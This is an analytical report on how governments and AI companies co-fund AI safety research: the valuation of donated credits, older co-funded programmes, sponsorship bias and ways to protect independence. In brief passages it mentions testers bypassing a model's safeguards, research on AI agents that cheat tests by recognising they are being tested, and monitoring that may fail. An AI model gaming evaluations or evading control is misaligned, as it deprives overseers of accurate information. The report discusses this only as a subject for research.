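On 14 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, for research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Nvidia plans to deliver it through its existing British cloud partners. Most of it will go to the wider research community, with some set aside for Imperial College London and for two laboratories led by the University of Oxford and University College London.

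An earlier CNA report implies an exchange rate of $80 to £60. At that rate, Nvidia's donation of computing is worth about £188 million in total, or £38 million a year. The annual sum is nearly two-thirds of the UK institute's planned budget, and the total is about seven times the size of the Alignment Project. However, the amount of computing depends on the hourly price Nvidia used to value the donation, which it has not published.

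At Isambard-AI's cost of about £1.26 per chip-hour, £38 million would buy about 30 million chip-hours a year, more than 60% of that machine's capacity. If the cloud companies charge twice as much for similar chips, researchers would get only about 15 million. In either case, Nvidia's own cost could be lower than the stated value, because partners that buy its chips may give it a discount.

### What are £200 million of credits worth?

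Valuation matters even more for the AI Biosecurity Lab, a national programme that the British government announced on 24 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting biological threats early and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government will provide £100 million. The official figures are in pounds, although some press reports, including Reid's, give this amount in euros.

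OpenAI offered £100 million in support and Anthropic up to £100 million. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also help, but the government gave no figure for the value of their contributions.

The Cabinet Office added the public money to the companies' offers and announced "up to £300mn", counting a pound of credit as equal to a pound of cash. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' share is cash. The government is providing a third of the headline total and all of the cash announced so far.

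If each stated pound of credits and other support is worth *v* pounds, the companies provide £200*v* million, and the public share of the total is 100 ÷ (100 + 200*v*).

| Real value of each stated £1 | Company support | Total | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.00 | £200m | £300m | 33% |
| 50p | £100m | £200m | 50% |
| 25p | £50m | £150m | 67% |

The government is therefore the junior partner, an equal partner or the main funder, depending on a number that nobody has published.

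The table's figures also depend on the companies delivering everything they promised and the lab using all of it. Anthropic promised up to £100 million, so it could give less without breaking its promise. If Anthropic gave half and every credit was worth its full price, the public share would be 40%. Unused credits would lower the value of the support further. If the lab used 60% of the companies' support, and each pound used was worth 60p, the £200 million would be worth £72 million, and the public share would be 58%.

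#### Price, cost and usefulness

Companies usually value credits at list price, which is what an ordinary customer would pay. That price includes profit and helps recover the cost of developing the model. It may also be higher than the price a large customer would negotiate.

Donating access to an AI model often costs a company much less than the price it charges customers. The company has already trained the model, so answering a lab's requests takes only some extra electricity and computing time. This costs little when the company has spare chips, but if its chips are fully occupied, it may have to turn away paying customers, and the donation could then cost it almost the full price. Companies rarely publish these costs, so outsiders can't tell how generous an offer is.

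The value of donated credits to a lab depends on what the lab would have bought with cash instead. Suppose a company announces a donation of credits at their list price of £10 million, and records in its accounts the £3 million it costs to provide the service. If the lab had received £10 million in cash, it would have spent £4 million on the company's models and the rest on scientists and equipment. The credits therefore save the lab £4 million, and the remaining £6 million in credits pays for work it would not have bought at full price. If that work is worth half its price to the lab, the whole donation is worth £7 million to it.

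Model access can be worth more than its price. The lab will have trusted access to advanced models that ordinary customers may not be able to use, perhaps because the models could also help someone make a weapon. Public money could not buy that access if the companies refused to sell it. The government should value access separately from credits, because a single discount for everything the companies provide would ignore this extra value.

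The lab may also struggle to use so many credits. The government has not said how long any of the funding will last. If the lab spread the companies' £200 million over five years and hired 100 technical staff, about as many as the UK institute has, each person would have £400,000 of company support to use every year, several times what most researchers earn. Automated searches for new drugs or vaccines could use that much, but the staff would first have to build them and then find money for laboratory experiments to check the results. Over the same five years, the government's £100 million would provide £20 million a year for all the lab's salaries, equipment and buildings.

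Counting the credits at full value therefore probably overstates their worth, but there isn't enough evidence to choose between half and a quarter of that value. The government could greatly improve the estimate by publishing how many credits the lab uses each year, what a large customer would have paid for them and when they expire.

These doubts affect the Alignment Project less. If its AWS credits come on top of the £27 million, counting them at half their stated value lowers the share provided by OpenAI and AWS only from 33% to 27%. More than half of what the two companies offered was cash, which grantees can spend on whatever their research needs.

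## What do older co-funded programmes show?

Governments and companies shared research costs long before they did so for AI security. The US and Israel have supported joint projects by their companies since 1977. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry have jointly funded air pollution research since 1980. In 2024, technology firms promised $110 million to two partnerships between American and Japanese universities. Organisers of such programmes must decide who pays, who chooses the research and what happens to the results, and the AI security agreements mostly leave these questions open.

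### The BIRD Foundation

The Binational Industrial Research and Development (BIRD) Foundation helps American and Israeli companies develop new products together. The two governments set it up in May 1977 with an endowment, which the foundation invests so that it can spend the income. Each government contributed $30 million, according to a news report from the time, JTA's *U.S., Israel Establish Foundation to Promote Joint Economic Activity*. The BIRD Foundation's *Partnering for Progress* (2007) reports that they raised the endowment to $110 million in 1984.

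The endowment has paid for most of BIRD's work. By the end of 2025, the endowment had earned about $351 million in interest and companies had repaid about $119 million, according to the BIRD Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). BIRD had paid out about $412 million in grants under its main programme. Because three-quarters of its income came from interest, BIRD could keep making grants without asking two legislatures for money every year.

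Inflation is the weak point of this arrangement. When the Economic Strategy Institute's *A Certain Future for the U.S.-Israel Technology Partnership* appeared in about 2012, the endowment had not grown since 1984. Israel had agreed to add money for 2012 to 2016, but the US had not decided whether to match it. If two governments insist on paying equal shares, a delay by one can hold up both contributions.

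#### How a project works

In its handbook for applicants, the BIRD Foundation (2025) requires every project in its main programme to pair an American company with an unrelated Israeli one. Each company must account for at least 30% of the combined budget, so a company can't qualify by adding a foreign partner in name only. BIRD pays up to half of a project's cost, to a maximum of $1.5 million.

The Israel Innovation Authority and NIST, the agency that houses the US centre, each appoint experts to grade the proposals. BIRD adds its own grade, and a board with three officials from each government decides. The process can take as little as 17 weeks from the first meeting to the first payment, although the board normally meets only twice a year.

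Suppose an American company and an Israeli company plan a two-year, $2 million project to build a tool that detects intruders in hospital networks. The American company will spend $1.2 million and the Israeli company $800,000. BIRD agrees to pay half, so it gives them $600,000 and $400,000 respectively, and they find the other $1 million themselves. They can expect five instalments of about $200,000, shared between them, with one at the start and one after every six months. If the project cost $4 million, BIRD would pay only its limit of $1.5 million, or 37.5%.

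After the project ends, the companies pay BIRD 5% of their sales of the product. The most they can owe is 100% of the grant in the first year, rising to 150% from the fifth. BIRD adjusts these amounts for inflation, which is not shown in the table.

| Year after the project | Sales | Paid that year | Paid so far | Most they can owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2m | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1m |
| 2 | $5m | $250,000 | $350,000 | $1.13m |
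| 3 | $8m | $400,000 | $750,000 | $1.25m |
| 4 | $10m | $500,000 | $1.25m | $1.38m |
| 5 | $10m | $250,000 | $1.5m | $1.5m |

In the fifth year, 5% of sales would be $500,000, but the companies pay only $250,000 because that brings them to the limit. If the product had never sold, they would normally have owed nothing. According to the BIRD Foundation's *BIRD Repayment Models* (2025), companies with revenues below $2 million can choose instead to pay 7% of their revenue growth for up to five years.

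The BIRD Foundation takes no shares in the companies it funds and no rights to their inventions. But its standard contract, the *Cooperation and Project Funding Agreement* (2025), lets both governments use the results for public purposes. They pay the normal licence fee if the technology is on sale, and nothing otherwise. A company that abandons a project without BIRD's consent must repay the grant immediately, with interest.

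#### Has it worked?

BIRD has lasted, and it brings in private money. In May 2026 its board approved $7.5 million for seven projects worth $20 million in total, according to the BIRD Foundation's *From Smart Agriculture to Mental Health* (2026), so the companies are covering more than 60% of the cost. Over its history, BIRD has recovered about 29 cents for each dollar it paid out, which makes it much closer to a grant programme than to a lender.

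The evidence for wider economic benefits is weaker. The Economic Strategy Institute did its evaluation for BIRD and two other US-Israel foundations, and urged the US government to give them more money. It reported that the American company KLA turned a $675,000 grant in 1992 into annual sales of $100 million, but one great success is weak evidence of how the typical project performs. It estimated that the three foundations had created 18,000 to 50,000 American jobs, and thought the true number could be 200,000 or more.

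The Economic Strategy Institute also put BIRD's total investment at $400 million, while BIRD's own accounts show payments of $329 million by the end of 2015. The institute may have adjusted for inflation or counted grants that BIRD had approved but not yet paid. Either way, BIRD's accounts are a better guide to what BIRD spent.

#### What carries over to AI security

The rule about partners would carry over easily. A British-Canadian fund could require researchers in each country to do at least 30% of every project, which would make them work together instead of just sharing a funding competition. In the Alignment Project, by contrast, Canada's contribution supports Canadian projects. A 30% minimum could work for two or three countries but not for four, because the minimum shares would total 120%.

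Repayment from sales, as in BIRD, would not suit research co-funded by AI developers. A company in BIRD wants a product to sell, so it gains when the research succeeds. An AI developer may be funding research into flaws in its own model, and a successful project could delay a release and cost it money. There would usually be no sales from which to take the 5% repayment. Repayment could still suit companies that make security tools, such as the small British firms in the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

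BIRD's penalty for leaving is also hard to copy. It works because BIRD gives money to companies and can ask for it back. In AI security, companies often give the support, so a government has nothing to reclaim if a developer withdraws its credits or its model. The government would need the developer's written promise to support a project until the end.

AI security research also needs different publication rules from BIRD's. BIRD keeps information confidential if the companies mark it that way, and its contract does not require them to publish what they find. Those terms are reasonable for product development, but an AI developer could use them to hide evidence that its model is dangerous.

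In 2022, BIRD began a cybersecurity programme with the US Department of Homeland Security and the Israel National Cyber Directorate. A university can take part if its partner is a company. By the end of 2025, the programme had approved six projects and signed contracts for four, and the two governments had provided about $5 million. Its latest call for proposals included AI tools for cybersecurity, but the two projects approved in 2025 protect internet routing and hospital imaging systems. Two allies and their companies are already sharing the cost of security research, though the programme aims to develop products rather than to find out what advanced AI models can do.

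### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston studies how air pollution affects people's health. It began because the American government and the car makers didn't trust each other's science. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1977 required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. HEI's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* calls the result "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives decided there must be a better way, and HEI opened in 1980.

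The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provides half of the core budget of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), and the motor industry provides the other half, according to Heierbacher's *Health Effects Institute (United States)* (2010). The institute's own *HEI Sponsors* is a little less exact, stating that HEI "typically receives balanced funding" from the two sides and that other organisations pay for special projects. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) gives the agency's contribution for 2015 to 2020 as $25 million, or about $5 million a year. If the split was equal, the industry paid about the same.

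#### Who chooses and checks the studies

Even with equal funding, sponsors could make the research less trustworthy by steering it towards convenient questions. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) therefore asks independent experts to select, oversee and review the research, according to *About HEI*. One committee chooses the studies and follows their progress, and another reviews the finished work. The reviewers had no part in choosing the studies, so they are more likely to criticise them, and HEI publishes their comments with the report.

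HEI has used similar rules in a newer programme on oil and gas, which governments, energy companies and foundations fund together. HEI Energy's *Our mission* promises a board with no ties to the sponsors, committees of scientists vetted for conflicts of interest, and open communication of all results. The last rule is particularly important because a sponsor that cannot choose the studies might still try to suppress results it dislikes.

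Congress also asked its audit office, GAO, to examine the quality and credibility of HEI's research, its cost, and whether HEI had reduced disputes over scientific data. GAO published the resulting report, *Air Quality Standards* (1986), only six years after HEI opened. An AI security fund could plan a similar outside review from the start.

#### The reanalysis

The hardest test of HEI's rules came in the late 1990s. Two large American studies, the Harvard Six Cities Study and one using American Cancer Society data, had found higher death rates in cities with more fine-particle pollution. EPA relied on them when it set strict new limits in 1997. Industry groups and some members of Congress wanted the underlying data, which included private health records.

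HEI arranged for a separate team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, to see the data instead. The team checked the records, repeated the original calculations and tried other statistical methods. In 2000, it reported that the main findings held up. It also found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide was linked to mortality in the Cancer Society data.

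The motor industry had therefore helped to fund an organisation that confirmed the case for stricter limits. This is only one example, but it is good evidence that companies can pay for research without controlling its findings. Critics of the original studies also had less reason to dismiss HEI's result, since industry was one of its main funders.

#### What carries over to AI security

Reanalysis would be the easiest part of HEI's work to copy. In 2024, the British and American institutes published different scores for OpenAI's o1 on the same British cyber tasks. A neutral team with access to the private tasks and the records of each attempt could have found out which score was correct. It would not have needed to publish the tasks, just as Krewski's team did not need to publish anyone's health records.

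The circumstances that made HEI possible are harder to reproduce. The law required car makers to study their emissions, so they had to pay for research and stood to gain if regulators trusted it. AI developers mostly cooperate voluntarily, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

HEI also studies pollution from many companies' vehicles. If exhaust turns out to be more harmful than people thought, every car maker faces the same problem and none loses customers to a rival. Many AI security tests, by contrast, concern one company's model. That company has a stronger reason to object to a bad result, which its competitors may welcome. An AI fund could reduce this problem by testing several developers' models at once.

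Scientists can also measure the air without a car maker's permission, but an AI developer could block a study by refusing access to a closed model, even if it had no say in which studies were chosen. HEI's timetable would also be too slow for some AI research. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists EPA support for HEI's 2025 to 2030 plan, while AI developers may replace a model within months. HEI's approach is therefore better suited to long-term questions, such as whether a type of safeguard works, than to tests just before a release.

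### The US-Japan university partnerships

On 9 April 2024, the US and Japan announced two AI research partnerships, one between the University of Washington and the University of Tsukuba and the other between Carnegie Mellon University and Keio University. Companies promised a combined $110 million. U.S. Embassy Tokyo's *The United States and Japan Announce Two New University-Corporate AI Partnerships* (2024) lists Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Arm and SoftBank among the contributors, along with nine unnamed Japanese companies.

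Nvidia and Amazon each promised $25 million, according to the University of Washington's *UW joins $110 million cross-Pacific effort to advance artificial intelligence* (2024). That money supports the partnership between the universities of Washington and Tsukuba, which GeekWire reported would split it. Microsoft, Arm and Japanese companies are providing the other $60 million for Carnegie Mellon and Keio, according to The Columbian's *Microsoft, Amazon and UW partner with Japan for AI research and expansion*. Carnegie Mellon also lists SoftBank, Arm's parent company, as a supporter.

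The total is about three times the size of the Alignment Project, although it may not all be cash. Carnegie Mellon expected "funding and collaboration" from its three sponsors, which could include staff time or equipment. The announcements give no breakdown.

Neither partnership concentrates on AI security. Washington and Tsukuba planned AI research, entrepreneurship, worker training and projects to put AI to use in society. Carnegie Mellon and Keio chose robots, life sciences, scientific discovery, AI that works alongside people, and AI that handles several languages and types of data. Some of this could make AI safer, especially the research on how people and autonomous systems work together. But most of it would help the sponsors develop or sell AI, and they might be less willing to fund research that could delay their products.

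Gina Raimondo took part in announcing the Japanese partnerships eight days after she signed the AI security memorandum with the UK. The partnerships had a budget, which the memorandum lacked, but no equivalent to its specific task. The U.S. Embassy in Tokyo announced no targets or reporting dates, so outsiders have no official standard for judging the results so far.

The partnerships do show that two allied governments can bring company money into a bilateral AI project. They had already used the same approach in 2023, when IBM, Google and Micron promised $210 million for university programmes in quantum computing and semiconductors. Universities in both countries take part, and neither government has to send taxpayers' money abroad. This could work for AI security if the governments insisted on the subject and let independent scientists choose the projects. However, they would have little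 power to insist unless they put public money into the fund.

### Which rules would suit an AI security fund?

The equal split between government and industry at the Health Effects Institute (HEI) would be a good starting point, but it would give each AI developer more power than a car maker has there. In 1986, HEI's funders included 24 vehicle and engine manufacturers. If they had shared half the cost equally, each would have paid about 2% of the total. If four AI developers did the same, each would pay 12.5%.

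In a fund with £10 million a year, each developer would contribute £1.25 million. If one left and the governments kept to an equal split with industry, they would have to cut their own contribution by the same amount. The fund would shrink by £2.5 million, so a developer that provided an eighth of the budget could put a quarter of it at risk by leaving.

Collecting the money in advance would weaken that threat. An endowment like BIRD's would need about £250 million to provide £10 million a year at a 4% return. That is more than nine times the size of the Alignment Project. Governments could instead ask every contributor to pay five years of contributions at the start. This would take £50 million and be enough to finish most projects even if a company did not renew.

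Equal shares are also hard to measure when companies give credits, as they do to the AI Biosecurity Lab. A balanced fund should therefore count only cash towards each share and treat credits and model access as extras.

Independent scientists would be better placed to choose the research than BIRD's board of officials. Government institutes might apply for the money themselves, and officials could be reluctant to fund a study that criticised their own institute's tests. Some of the scientists would need security clearance, which would make them harder to find.

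The table compares the three programmes' rules. A dash means that the US embassy's announcement did not cover the point.

| Programme | Who pays | Who chooses the research | Who owns the results | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD Foundation | The endowment pays up to half, and the companies pay the rest | Three officials from each government, with advice from experts | The companies, with rights of use for both governments | Companies need BIRD's consent or must repay the grant with interest |
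| Health Effects Institute | EPA and the motor industry, about half each | Independent scientists | HEI publishes them for everyone | EPA can decline to renew its grants, and companies can probably stop paying |
| US-Japan university partnerships | Technology firms and other companies | Probably the universities | — | — |

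## Can research stay independent of the firms that help fund it?

Some of the companies that back the Alignment Project also build the AI models whose risks it studies. They may benefit from research that makes their products look safe, and lose money if it makes them look dangerous. Critics of this arrangement can argue from three premises:

1. AI companies help to pay for research into the risks of their own products.
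2. They control access to the models that researchers need to study.
3. They can withdraw the money or the access.

Researchers who want to keep company funding would have a reason to avoid questions and findings the companies would dislike. Even if nobody threatens them, researchers who hope for another grant may choose a safer subject, and outsiders will never learn about the studies they decided not to propose.

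### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is true of the Alignment Project and the AI Biosecurity Lab. It does not seem to be true of the UK institute's own tests, because taxpayers pay its testers and no published agreement includes a payment from a developer. Much of the Alignment Project's research is also too general to threaten any particular product. If Bergemann and Morris found that some rules fail to keep AI systems under control, the result might embarrass the whole industry, but OpenAI would be unlikely to lose customers over it.

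Researchers who study closed models usually depend on the developers for access. The Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that brings together governments, companies and charities, consulted researchers and funders in ten countries. Its *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) reports that access has improved mainly for a few national bodies and approved evaluators. Other researchers still rely on arrangements that developers can withdraw. Some governments are starting to make access compulsory, but mostly for regulators and the evaluators they choose. Anyone can study open models, but these models lag behind the best closed ones.

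The third premise is stronger for access than for money. A company can decline to renew a donation, but it may find it harder to back out of a grant it has already signed. It is unclear how much harder, because DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* covers only the projects the British government funds, and the other backers may use different terms. Researchers can also lose money from funders who have no wish to influence them. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a fund that committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months, and the researchers lost that support when FTX collapsed in 2022.

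Access to models is easier to withdraw than funding because developers mostly grant access voluntarily. It is also harder to replace. If OpenAI stopped contributing to the Alignment Project, the British government could easily find another £5.6 million, but only OpenAI can provide access to its unreleased models.

### Four routes of influence

A company could influence research by funding only subjects it likes, favoring researchers it trusts for grants, asking for changes to a paper before publication, or giving only friendly testers access to its next model.

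Influence over which topics are studied is probably the hardest kind to detect, and companies are not the only funders who have it. According to the Paris Peace Forum, AI safety research grew after 2016 largely because of one foundation's money, so that foundation's preferences shaped fellowships, academic grants and new organisations. Any large funder will have some effect of this kind, but a company also has a financial interest in the findings.

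Companies influence what gets researched even when they provide no funding. Of the AI models that experts identified as notable in 2025, 87 came from industry and one from a university. Research that requires the largest models therefore happens mostly inside companies, where outsiders have no say in which questions are studied.

### What does drug research show?

Medicine has much better evidence on sponsorship than AI does. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a study by the medical research reviewer Cochrane that was updated in 2017, examines whether companies that pay for research on their own drugs and devices get better results. It combines 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies with others. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

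The reviewers expressed the differences as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of company-sponsored studies with a certain outcome, divided by the share of other studies with that outcome. A ratio of 1 means no difference. A dash means the review's summary gives no grade.

| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
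| Results on harm favour the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | — |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | — |

If 60 of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of 100 company-sponsored studies did. The interval for results on harm is so wide that sponsorship could have no effect on them, or a large one in either direction.

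The company-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of their methods, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who checked only the methods would therefore miss the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including through the framing of the question, the analysis, and "spin" in the conclusions. A company could, for example, compare its new drug with too low a dose of an old one in an otherwise well-run trial.

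Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, which is too strong for evidence that the review grades as moderate at best. Companies may also sponsor more trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce more favorable results without any bias. But this would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored trials agreed less often with the trials' own results.

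Another study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, is more relevant to co-funding. It examines 409 trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Adding other funders may help, though the comparison can't prove it, and 80% is still a high share. The results also favoured the sponsor in 91% of trials with a company employee among the authors and 79% of those without one, a gap about as large as the one for funding. The UK institute plans to publish joint papers with Google DeepMind, and if the pattern holds in AI, company authorship could matter as much as company funding.

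Sponsorship doesn't always inflate results. In animal studies of statins, a type of cholesterol drug, research without company money found larger benefits, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. Even so, 18 of the 19 company-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible explanation for the smaller benefits in company-sponsored studies is that companies want accurate results before they pay for expensive human trials. AI developers have a similar reason to want accurate tests before a release, but less reason to want the results published.

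### Does this carry over to AI?

There are good reasons to expect some of the same bias in AI research. An AI developer can gain or lose a lot from a single result, as a drug company can. AI testers also have more freedom than people who run drug trials. They decide which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow, which tools the model can use and how hard to work at getting its best performance. Any of these choices can change the result without breaking a rule.

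The companies in the Alignment Project do not design or run the studies, whereas drug companies often do both in the trials they sponsor. It is also harder to say which results would favour the AI companies. A developer that was about to rely on a way of monitoring AI may be grateful to a researcher who shows that it doesn't work. A finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises how capable the model is. Sponsorship could therefore bias AI research in different directions, and counting favourable results might not reveal the bias.

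No comparison as large as Cochrane's seems to exist for AI security research. The Alignment Project's grantees have had little time to publish since their awards in February 2026, so the best evidence for now comes from the UK institute's own tests. In 2024 the institute reported that its testers had routinely bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic still joined the Alignment Project as a backer the following year, and in April 2026 the institute published its findings on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

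These cases suggest that the institute is willing to publish bad news about a company that supports its work, but they are not very hard tests. Anthropic was not yet a backer in 2024, and it may not have minded readers learning how capable Mythos was. Most of what is known about the institute's 2025 work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards comes from the companies. A harder test would be whether the institute would publish a serious weakness that a backer had not fixed and wanted kept secret. Outsiders can't tell how often it has faced that choice, because it does not publish all its findings.

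### Why take the money?

The usual argument for company funding is that other sources provide too little. The Paris Peace Forum estimates that charities spend about $1 on AI safety and security research for every $400 the world invests in making AI more capable.

The ratio of 400 to 1 doesn't match the figures behind it. The paper puts charitable funding at about $200 million a year and investment in AI capabilities at "hundreds of billions of dollars". At 400 to 1, that investment would be only $80 billion. Even $200 billion, the lowest figure that fits that description, would make the ratio 1,000 to 1.

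But the ratio leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety. Counting just the UK institute's planned budget of about $80 million a year would lower the ratio from 1,000 to 1 to about 710 to 1. Nobody seems to know how much further the companies' own safety teams would lower it. Much of the investment in capabilities also pays for data centres, which can run safety research as well as commercial products. The gap is clearly very large, but 400 to 1 is not a reliable measure of it.

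The ratio also doesn't show that researchers need company money, since governments could pay more. According to the paper, the way funders allocate money is more to blame than a shortage of it. The British government has funded such work alone. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, according to Transformer, more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. But few other funders give so much. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight research in 2024. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project is more than 60% of that.

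The need for computing is a stronger argument for accepting company support. Models often do better in tests when evaluators spend more on computing, so a poorly funded tester will underestimate what a model can do. The Paris Peace Forum warns that such a tester ends up "reporting the limits of its budget as the limits of the system". A researcher who refuses a company's computing credits to stay independent could therefore make the company's model look safer than it is. Public supercomputers can solve part of this problem, but they can't run a closed model that its developer won't provide.

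It makes sense to accept company support first where governments can't replace it, which puts access to closed models ahead of computing, and cash last. The largest known company contribution to the Alignment Project is in cash, but cash is the easiest kind of support to separate from the company's control.

### How well is the Alignment Project protected?

UK AISI, not the companies, chose the research topics, and it wrote that it had deliberately concentrated on areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate. This is a good safeguard against companies steering the agenda. However, applicants were asked, under one selection criterion, to consider how their work fits "industry or regulatory needs". That is reasonable for research meant to be used, but it may have given a small advantage to projects that companies already wanted.

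The rules for choosing grantees are less reassuring. Each funder could review and score applications by its own criteria. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, a panel "independent of assigned Research Sponsors" made the final assessment, but a "Research Sponsor" here is the person who helped an applicant improve the proposal. The rule stops these people from judging applicants they helped, but it doesn't exclude companies.

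Funders had another way to affect selection. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows the institute's partners to remove an applicant who fails their background checks. It names Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the funders, so both could have used these powers in the first round. It is unclear whether they did, or how much weight the institute gave their scores. If a company disliked a project, the institute could presumably still pay for it with public money. This is the main benefit of a pooled fund, but it works only while the public share is large enough.

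OpenAI had less opportunity to interfere, since its support became public only when ministers announced the awards. In any later round, applicants would know from the start that OpenAI was a backer. The institute could protect that round by having companies commit their money before applications open and not letting them score proposals.

Publication depends partly on who funds the research. The institute judged applicants on their plans for sharing findings. The government's grant terms are standard and non-negotiable, but the other funders can set their own, so a company could in theory demand more control over a paper than the government does. Every grant should have the same publication clause, whoever funds it.

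The project discloses the names of its backers and grantees, but it does not seem to have published which backer pays for which grant. Researchers were able to measure the effect of sponsorship in medicine because most drug trial reports name their funders. If the institute published who paid for each of the 60 grants, someone could make a similar comparison for AI in a few years, at almost no cost to the project.

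None of these safeguards covers future access to models. A grantee who publishes a paper that embarrasses a company can keep the grant but lose early access to the company's next model. The institute could lose access too, and it also has a conflict of interest because it raises research money from companies it tests. If a separate public body ran the fund, the institute's testers would have one less reason to keep these companies happy.

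#### The OpenAI director on the advisory board

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is one of the project's expert advisers. He is also on OpenAI's board, as Transformer reported when the project launched. The project's website lists only his university post.

UK AISI says the advisers' role is to "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. The official accounts do not support Computer Weekly's description of the project as "led by" the advisory board. There is no public sign that the advisers voted on proposals, so Kolter's most likely influence is on the choice of topics.

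Kolter was already an adviser about seven months before OpenAI became a backer, so the company's donation did not secure his seat. He is also an expert in the subject, and excluding everyone with ties to an AI company would deprive the project of many of the people who know most about how these models work. But an OpenAI director has duties to the company, and the company has an interest in which of its weaknesses researchers study.

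Advisers with no link to a large developer can also have conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio, for example, is an adviser, and his non-profit LawZero received a grant. The project doesn't seem to have published a rule requiring people to step aside from decisions in which they have an interest. It should publish one, along with each adviser's outside posts. Under such a rule, Kolter could still advise on mathematics or training methods, but he would leave the room when the others discussed research on OpenAI's models.

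### Companies have more say in AI Forge

The US government gave companies a larger role in AI Forge, a national programme of university research on AI for defence and intelligence. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed the programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and works closely with the US centre. In January 2026 eight leading AI companies attended a workshop with the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), they reached a consensus on the programme's research challenges, which it will revise every six months.

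The companies therefore helped to set the research agenda, whereas the UK institute set the Alignment Project's agenda itself. They will probably keep some of this influence, because NSF plans a forum of universities, companies and government bodies that will "fund, guide and manage" the projects. But according to AI Forge, a smaller Governing Council chooses which teams can pitch their ideas and which ones win. The programme's website does not name the council's members, so it is unclear whether the companies will help to choose the grantees.

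DARPA's *AI Forge* tells companies that by taking part they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. This means they can help design the checks that their own products may later have to pass. Companies have useful knowledge to contribute, but this is a more direct conflict of interest than anything the Alignment Project has announced.

So far the companies don't seem to have softened the agenda. One of the 15 challenges is to find the causes of an AI system's failures without seeing inside the model, which would make researchers less dependent on developers. Another is to design tests that an AI agent can't cheat by recognising that it is being tested. However, nobody outside the workshop knows which topics the participants rejected. DARPA also describes the research as "pre-competitive", meaning it addresses problems all the companies share. A study that ranked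 the companies' safeguards would probably not qualify.

AI Forge has a stronger rule than the Alignment Project on who can use the results. Universities are expected to release what they produce under permissive open-source licences, so no company can keep a useful tool to itself. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) also warns that company representatives who join the forum may see the summaries of expertise that universities submit. The risk is small because these summaries are not research proposals, but universities should ask for stricter rules before they submit a plan to attack a particular company's model.

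The programme is open only to American universities, and its lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Allied institutes can't take part directly, although they could use any open-source results. The first projects can cost up to $1.5 million each and last 12 months. The website lists no active projects yet, so there is no research from which to judge the companies' influence.

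### Would a compulsory levy be better?

Governments could make AI developers pay for research instead of asking them to. Each large developer would pay a fixed share of its revenue or costs to a public body, and independent scientists would choose the projects. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already raises money in a similar way, by charging fees to the firms it regulates.

Under a levy, a company that disliked a paper couldn't withdraw its money, though it might still withdraw other support. Researchers would have no reason to feel grateful to the company. Developers that now give nothing would have to contribute too. All of them would pay in cash, so nobody would have to work out what donated credits are worth.

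The rate could be low. A levy of 0.1% on operating costs of $12 billion, roughly what Anthropic spent in a year, would raise $12 million, or about £9 million. One company would then pay the equivalent of a third of the Alignment Project's total funding every year. But the UK could probably charge only for business that a company does in the country. If that were a tenth of the total, the levy would raise £900,000.

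Companies can afford to give more. In October 2026, eleven of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the Genesis Mission, an American government science programme, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. OpenAI's non-cash pledge of $200 million was about 27 times its grant to the Alignment Project. But companies that give voluntarily can put most of their support into energy, health and space research and much less into studying the risks of their own products, whereas a levy would let the public body choose the research subject.

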